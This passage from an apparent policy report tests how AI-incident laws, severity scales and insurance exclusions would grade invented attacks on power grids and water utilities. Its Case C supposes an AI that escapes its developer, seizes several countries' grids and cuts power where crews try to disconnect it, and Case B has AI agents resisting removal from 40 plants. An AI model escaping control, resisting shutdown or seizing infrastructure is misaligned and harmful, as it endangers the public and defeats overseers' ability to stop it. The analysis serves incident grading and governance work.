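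A regulator could read "management" too widely, because a company manages its infrastructure partly through staff rotas, maintenance records and billing. The attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only business systems, yet it disrupted management in this everyday sense. To keep the term tied to control, a regulator would have to ask whether staff could still direct the equipment.

The word "irreversible" is a much bigger obstacle because, taken literally, it excludes nearly every attack described so far. Ukrainian engineers restored power within six hours, and Norsk Hydro recovered its computers within weeks. A utility can reset a changed password and even replace a wrecked transformer, though the replacement may take years. A takeover that lasted a month would also be reversible if engineers eventually removed the attacker.

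A regulator could instead ask whether the disruption's effects are permanent. A lockout that let untreated water contaminate a town's only aquifer would then qualify, even if staff regained the pumps the next day. But this reading would test for harm rather than loss of control, and another part of the Act's definition already covers serious harm to health, property and the environment.

Under a third reading, which follows MITRE's distinction between denial and loss, a disruption would be irreversible if control did not return once the interference stopped. This fits the word "irreversible" less well than the literal reading does, but it gives the clause some effect. It would still exclude a case in which an attacker holds a plant for a month but the operators regain control as soon as the attacker is removed.

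The reporting deadlines make a literal reading of "irreversible" especially awkward. The Code of Practice gives developers two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Hardly anyone can know within two days that a disruption will never end, so developers should report a possible infrastructure incident on suspicion. Waiting for proof of irreversibility would defeat the purpose of the shortest deadline.

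The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Victims of an attack may not know whether a person or an AI sent the commands, so a developer could learn of its model's role weeks after a blackout and still report on time.

### A broad definition in the US Senate

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a Department of Energy testing programme for advanced AI. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, covering an AI that acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they did not intend, works beyond its intended scope, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity.

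This definition would arguably cover a coding assistant that edits one file outside its intended scope, but it might not cover an AI that seizes a power grid on its user's orders. The bill addresses the second case by treating threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure as a separate kind of "adverse AI incident". If an AI took part in the statewide lockout, the event could qualify as a threat to reliability even though the water was still flowing.

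The bill does not grade either kind of incident by severity, so an official could not use it to decide whether to respond first to the lockout or to the overactive coding assistant. It went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Grading an attack while it continues

The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, published in 2016 with a presidential directive on cyberattacks, lets officials grade an incident from 0 to 5 by its likely effects, without waiting for a final count of the losses. A level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on something of national importance, such as public safety, the economy or public confidence, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant one. Level 5, an emergency, is for an incident that poses an "imminent threat to the provision of wide-scale critical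 infrastructure services", to the stability of the national government or to American lives.

An imminent threat is enough for level 5, so officials could give the statewide lockout the highest grade before any service failed. Whether it deserved that grade would depend on how well utilities could run their pumps by hand. The threat would be modest if every utility had enough staff to do this, but the lockout could be an emergency if most had nobody to send and a heatwave was about to raise demand. The scale does not mention control, but officials cannot judge the threat without considering whether operators can override the intruder.

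The word "imminent" excludes most access that attackers hold in reserve. Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks threatened infrastructure, but few officials would have called an interruption imminent until the group prepared to act. If a military crisis had begun, the group's access might have moved up the scale within hours, even if nothing on the networks had changed.

CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System covers the intrusion in more detail. Its score, from 0 to 100, reflects how far the intruder has got, from the outer edge of the business network to the plant's safety systems, and how hard recovery will be. Both factors are relevant to the takeover test. But the system combines them with others, including who the attacker seems to be and what information has been lost, so a reader cannot tell from the total who controls the plant's equipment.

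The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out six categories of cyber incident in 2018, with 1 as the most serious. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, requires "sustained disruption of UK essential services" or an effect on national security. Either must also lead to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Category 2 covers an attack with a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. Category 3 includes attacks that pose a considerable risk to essential services.

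Category 1, the highest British category, requires severe consequences, while an American emergency requires only an imminent threat of them. A British version of the lockout would therefore not be in Category 1 while the water was flowing and nobody had suffered such consequences. It would probably start in Category 3 because of the risk, or in Category 2 if officials regarded the loss of remote control as a serious impact in itself. British officials could still respond urgently to a Category 2 attack.

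### Insurance and a state's ability to function

In August 2022, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its insurers that their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed cyberattacks that "significantly impair the ability of a state to function" or its security capabilities. The requirement applied to policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. Insurers wanted to avoid owing money to thousands of customers at once after an attack on a whole country.

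A victim loses its insurance cover if an attack crosses this threshold, but it may get more help if the attack is graded highly on a government scale. A water company might therefore ask the government to treat an attack as an emergency, then tell its insurer that the state had continued to function normally.

The statewide lockout would probably not trigger the exclusion, because a state can still largely function while its taps are running and its hospitals are open, even if engineers have to drive from pump to pump. An insurer might have a better case under the security capabilities part if the affected utilities supplied military bases, but it would have to show that the attack had significantly impaired the bases' defence role.

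The attacker's identity matters as much as the effects. If a hostile state ordered an obedient AI to black out a country, the exclusion could apply. If the same model caused the same blackout after escaping from a company's test, this exclusion would not apply, because no state had backed the attack. If nobody can establish what part the AI played or who directed it, the insurer and the policyholder may still be disputing the claim after the grid has been repaired.

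### The lockout under each rule

| Rule | What reaches the threshold or top level | Can lost control of a plant count by itself? | Would the statewide lockout reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | No | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | No, unless it created such a risk and the AI acted unsupervised or evaded control |
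| EU AI Act, infrastructure clause | Serious and irreversible disruption of management or operation | Yes, if irreversible | No, because staff can reset the controllers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Any "adverse AI incident"; no levels | Yes, as a threat to reliability | Yes, if an AI was involved |
| US severity schema, level 5 | Imminent threat to wide-scale services, government stability or lives | Only if it creates such a threat | Possibly, if staff cannot run the pumps by hand |
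| UK Category 1 | Sustained disruption or an effect on national security, with severe consequences or deaths | No | No |
| Lloyd's exclusion | State-backed attack that significantly impairs a state's functioning or security | No | Probably not |

If the intruder began to run the pumps, overrode the hand switches and resisted every attempt at removal, the lockout would become a takeover. Few of these answers would change while the intruder kept the tanks full. American officials would have more reason to declare a level 5 emergency, because staff could no longer intervene. The EU's clause would become easier to apply only if the intruder proved impossible to remove. If the intruder then stopped the pumps, the British category could rise as the shortage continued. The billion-dollar threshold in the three state laws would still depend on damaged or lost property, and an empty reservoir might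 not count towards it, whatever a week without water cost local residents.

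## Three invented attacks judged under each framework

The statewide lockout harmed nobody and stopped no service, so it shows little about how the frameworks treat attacks that kill people or last for months. Three more invented attacks, all on power supplies, cover such cases. Their deaths, costs and durations are illustrative, not forecasts. For each attack, we ask the same questions in the same order: who commands the equipment, whether staff can override the commands, whether they can remove the attacker, what part the AI plays, how large the loss is, and which thresholds it meets. For simplicity, we assume that every law and scale applies wherever the attack takes place.

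### Case A: a blackout ended by hand

Criminals use an AI model to help write a destructive program, then release it into a regional power company's network. The program wrecks equipment at several substations and then stops. The region has no electricity for 12 hours, until crews restore the supply by hand using the equipment that still works. Ten people die, and nobody else is seriously injured. Businesses lose $2.5 billion in output, and the power company loses $0.5 billion in property.

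Nobody commands the grid once the program has run. Crews can operate the surviving equipment and have no attacker to remove, so the attack counts as severe disruption. Nobody lost control of the AI, because it only gave advice and the criminals carried out the attack.

The losses come to $3 billion, which has a logarithm of about 9.48. This gives a score of 64 on Apollo's scale, just above the boundary of 62, so Case A counts as Bounded loss of control. That degree is meant for events that are difficult to contain, but the program in Case A had finished before anyone could try to contain it. The losses would have to be nearly 70 times larger to reach $200 billion, the lowest plausible reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

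Case A also falls below the harm threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU counts a single death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly, so Case A probably qualifies there. American officials would probably grade the attack at level 4, or at level 5 in the first hours, when they could not know how soon the power would return.

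### Case B: forty power plants held for three weeks

A hostile group uses AI agents to seize the control systems of 40 power plants. For three weeks the agents run the plants while the group issues demands to the government. The electricity supply continues and nobody dies. The plants cannot run without their control systems, so staff can shut a plant down but cannot operate it themselves. Whenever engineers restore one plant's computers, the agents regain command. Engineers finally rebuild all 40 control systems in a single night, after which the plants respond normally to their operators. The response costs $200 million, mostly for engineers and investigators.

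This attack is a takeover because the group commands the 40 power plants through its agents, staff cannot override the commands, and every attempt at removal fails for three weeks. The agents are attacking under orders, since members of the group approve their main decisions and can stop them at any time, so people have not lost control of any AI.

Case B's cost of $200 million gives it a score of 56, so it counts as a Deviation, the degree for events that are relatively easy to contain. That score would just pass the lower boundary of about 55 derived from the US government's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. But that threshold covers direct economic losses, which might not include the wages of the engineers who ended the attack.

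Case B does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It also falls outside SB 53. The group's threats might create the risk of more than 50 deaths that the law requires, but the AI must also have evaded control or acted without meaningful human oversight, and this group supervised its agents. The case does not meet the EU's definition either, because the attack disrupted the management of critical infrastructure for three weeks but not irreversibly. American officials could declare a level 5 emergency on the first day, because the group could cut off the electricity whenever it chose.

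### Case C: an AI that nobody can stop

An AI system escapes its developer's control and seizes the power grids and telephone networks of several countries. It holds them for five months and cuts off service to districts where crews try to disconnect it. About 6,000 people die, many of them because hospitals lose power or emergency calls do not connect. Economic losses reach $400 billion. Governments recover by replacing the control systems one region at a time.

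In Case C, the AI commands the equipment, staff cannot override it, and attempts to remove it fail for months. This is the only one of the three attacks that is both a takeover and a loss of control over AI.

It scores 79 and is classed as Bounded because people eventually recover. The score leaves out deaths, but counting each as a $10 million loss, close to the value American regulators use, would add $60 billion to the total and less than half a point to the score. The case meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm through both its deaths and its costs. It also meets SB 53's definition, since the AI evaded its developer's control and killed far more than 50 people. Even if a court treated each country's losses as a separate incident, each incident could easily exceed 50 deaths.

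| Framework | Case A: blackout | Case B: seized plants | Case C: uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part test | Severe disruption | Takeover | Takeover, with loss of control over AI |
| Apollo's score and degree | 64, Bounded | 56, Deviation | 79, Bounded |
| OpenAI's severe harm | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53's catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Probably, because people died | No, on a literal reading of "irreversible" | Yes, because people died |
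| US severity schema | Level 4, or 5 at first | Level 5 | Level 5 |

The row for OpenAI uses its wording of April 2025, so the rewrite announced in August may change those verdicts.

### Why the verdicts differ

Case B is a much clearer takeover than Case A, yet it has the lowest score of the three. Apollo's formula has one input, the cost in dollars, and three weeks of command over 40 power plants cost little because the group left them running. Apollo also designed the formula for loss of control over AI, which did not occur in either case. But a version restricted to uncontrolled AI would have the same weakness, because if the agents in Case B had acted on their own and the response had cost the same, the score would still be 56.

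SB 53 and the Apollo scale give different results for Case A because SB 53 counts only damage to "property". That includes the $0.5 billion of damaged equipment but not the $2.5 billion of lost output, which Apollo's total includes. If the two figures were reversed, the Apollo score would stay at 64 and the property damage would pass SB 53's threshold. Even then, the law would not cover the attack, because the AI acted under oversight and did not evade anyone's control.

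OpenAI's governance framework refers to "$1 billion of property damages or losses", which differs slightly from SB 53's wording, and the difference could matter here too. If "losses" includes lost output, Case A's $3 billion meets OpenAI's threshold but not SB 53's. An attack that causes many serious injuries but few deaths could meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's, because SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, while OpenAI's text mentions only fatalities.

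The EU's definition of a serious incident includes Cases A and C because it covers any death. Its clause on critical infrastructure, read literally, covers none of the three attacks, since engineers eventually restored control in all of them. The clause therefore adds nothing in Case C, even though an AI held several countries' grids for five months. Nobody died in Case B, so only that clause could have applied, and on a literal reading Case B is not a serious incident.

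Only the American schema and the three-part test rate Case B as at least as serious as Case A. The schema can do so because an "imminent threat" is enough for its highest level, whereas the other harm thresholds depend mostly on losses that have already occurred.

### What blackouts cost

Published estimates suggest that the sums in these cases are plausible. For their blackout scenario, Stix and colleagues used a rate of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour from a 2024 study of the Texas grid. At that rate, the $2.5 billion of lost output in Case A corresponds to 167,000 to 250,000 megawatt-hours of missing electricity. Over 12 hours, this is 14 to 21 gigawatts, or about 3 to 5 percent of average American demand, which is reasonable for one region.

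Accidental blackouts have cost similar amounts. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators from the two countries reported estimates of the US cost ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion. After Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, Spain's main employers' federation put the cost to the Spanish economy at about €1.6 billion.

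The best-known estimate for a cyberattack is much higher. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined an attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without electricity. Half of the supply returns within three days, but some areas have no power for up to two weeks. They estimated that the attack would cost the American economy $243 billion, including damaged equipment, lost sales and disrupted supply chains. The most extreme version costs more than $1 trillion and, according to Fortune (2015), involves twice as many generators.

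The researchers described their scenario as improbable but technologically possible. It is not a takeover, because the attackers use their command of the generators only to destroy them, and afterwards nobody runs the grid against its operators' wishes. On the Apollo scale, however, the main version scores 77 and the extreme version at least 81. The extreme version scores higher than Case C, in which an AI holds several countries' grids for months.

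If all of the $400 billion in Case C came from missing electricity, at the rate for the Texas grid, the average shortfall over five months would be only 7 to 11 gigawatts, about half the shortfall in Case A. The AI in Case C must therefore leave most of the power on most of the time.

These comparisons are rough because the Texas rate is for outages of less than a day and the Lloyd's figures date from 2015, before a decade of inflation and growing dependence on electricity. Neither problem changes the ranking of the three cases, because Apollo's formula is logarithmic and doubling the cost adds only about two points.

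### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose Case B lasts a day instead of three weeks. If engineers kept trying and failing to remove the agents until the next morning, the group still briefly took over the plants. If the first serious attempt succeeded, the event counts instead as manipulation and denial of control. If the cost of the response shrinks in proportion, to about $10 million, the Apollo score falls from 56 to 47. American officials could still have declared level 5 for that day.

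Suppose the attack lasts three weeks, but staff can run half of the plants by hand. Those 20 plants no longer count as taken over, because staff can override the agents. The other 20 still do, so the test has to be applied plant by plant. If the region can manage without the plants the group still holds, the threat is much weaker and officials might lower the grade.

If sending crews to run 20 plants for three weeks cost an extra $50 million, this change would also raise the Apollo score from 56 to 57, although the attackers would control half as much. Such a partial defence is realistic. In the Lloyd's scenario, protective equipment keeps the attackers from damaging generators at 57 percent of the control rooms they infect.

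One death in Case B would change other verdicts. If a technician died in an accident while trying to regain control of a plant, the EU could treat the attack as a serious incident because the AI indirectly led to a death. The attack would also meet the 2011 American threshold, which requires only one death. OpenAI's definition and SB 53 would still exclude it, and the group would have no more control of the plants than before.

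The score would change the most if the group carried out its threat. If each of the 40 plants produces 500 megawatts on average and the region has no spare capacity, switching them off for 12 hours would cost between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion at the Texas rate, about the same as Case A. Keeping them off for all three weeks would cost roughly $100 billion to $150 billion and raise the score from 56 to about 75. The extra 19 points reflect how the group used its control, since it commanded the same plants throughout.

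Finally, suppose that in Case C a hostile state directs the AI closely and can stop it at any time. The attack still kills six thousand people, causes $400 billion in losses and takes over the grids. But there is no loss of control over AI, and SB 53's definition no longer applies, because the AI acts with human oversight and does not evade its user. The AI's developer might have no duty under that law to report the deadliest of the three attacks.

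### Common errors

An attack can cause large losses without leaving the attacker in control. The blackout in Case A cost 15 times as much as the response in Case B, but the criminals in Case A controlled nothing by the time crews arrived. In the Lloyd's scenario, operators shut down undamaged generators across the region until they understand what has happened, so part of the blackout comes from their caution. Responders who mistake such damage for a takeover may spend the first hours looking for an intruder who has left, while the grid needs repair crews.

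Continued service also does not prove that a system is safe. The customers in Case B would have noticed nothing if the group had kept its demands secret. In the Lloyd's scenario, malicious software sits in control rooms for months before the attack while the electricity supply stays normal. A few companies notice extra traffic on their networks, but they take it for a fault, reinstall the affected machines and do not warn other companies.

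Finally, people may mistake a model's rating for an attack. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra described what the model could do with the right tools and access, not an attack that had happened. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes another model with the same rating, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun to release fixes, and OpenAI had sent the maintainers of the Linux operating system 304 critical findings with proposed repairs.
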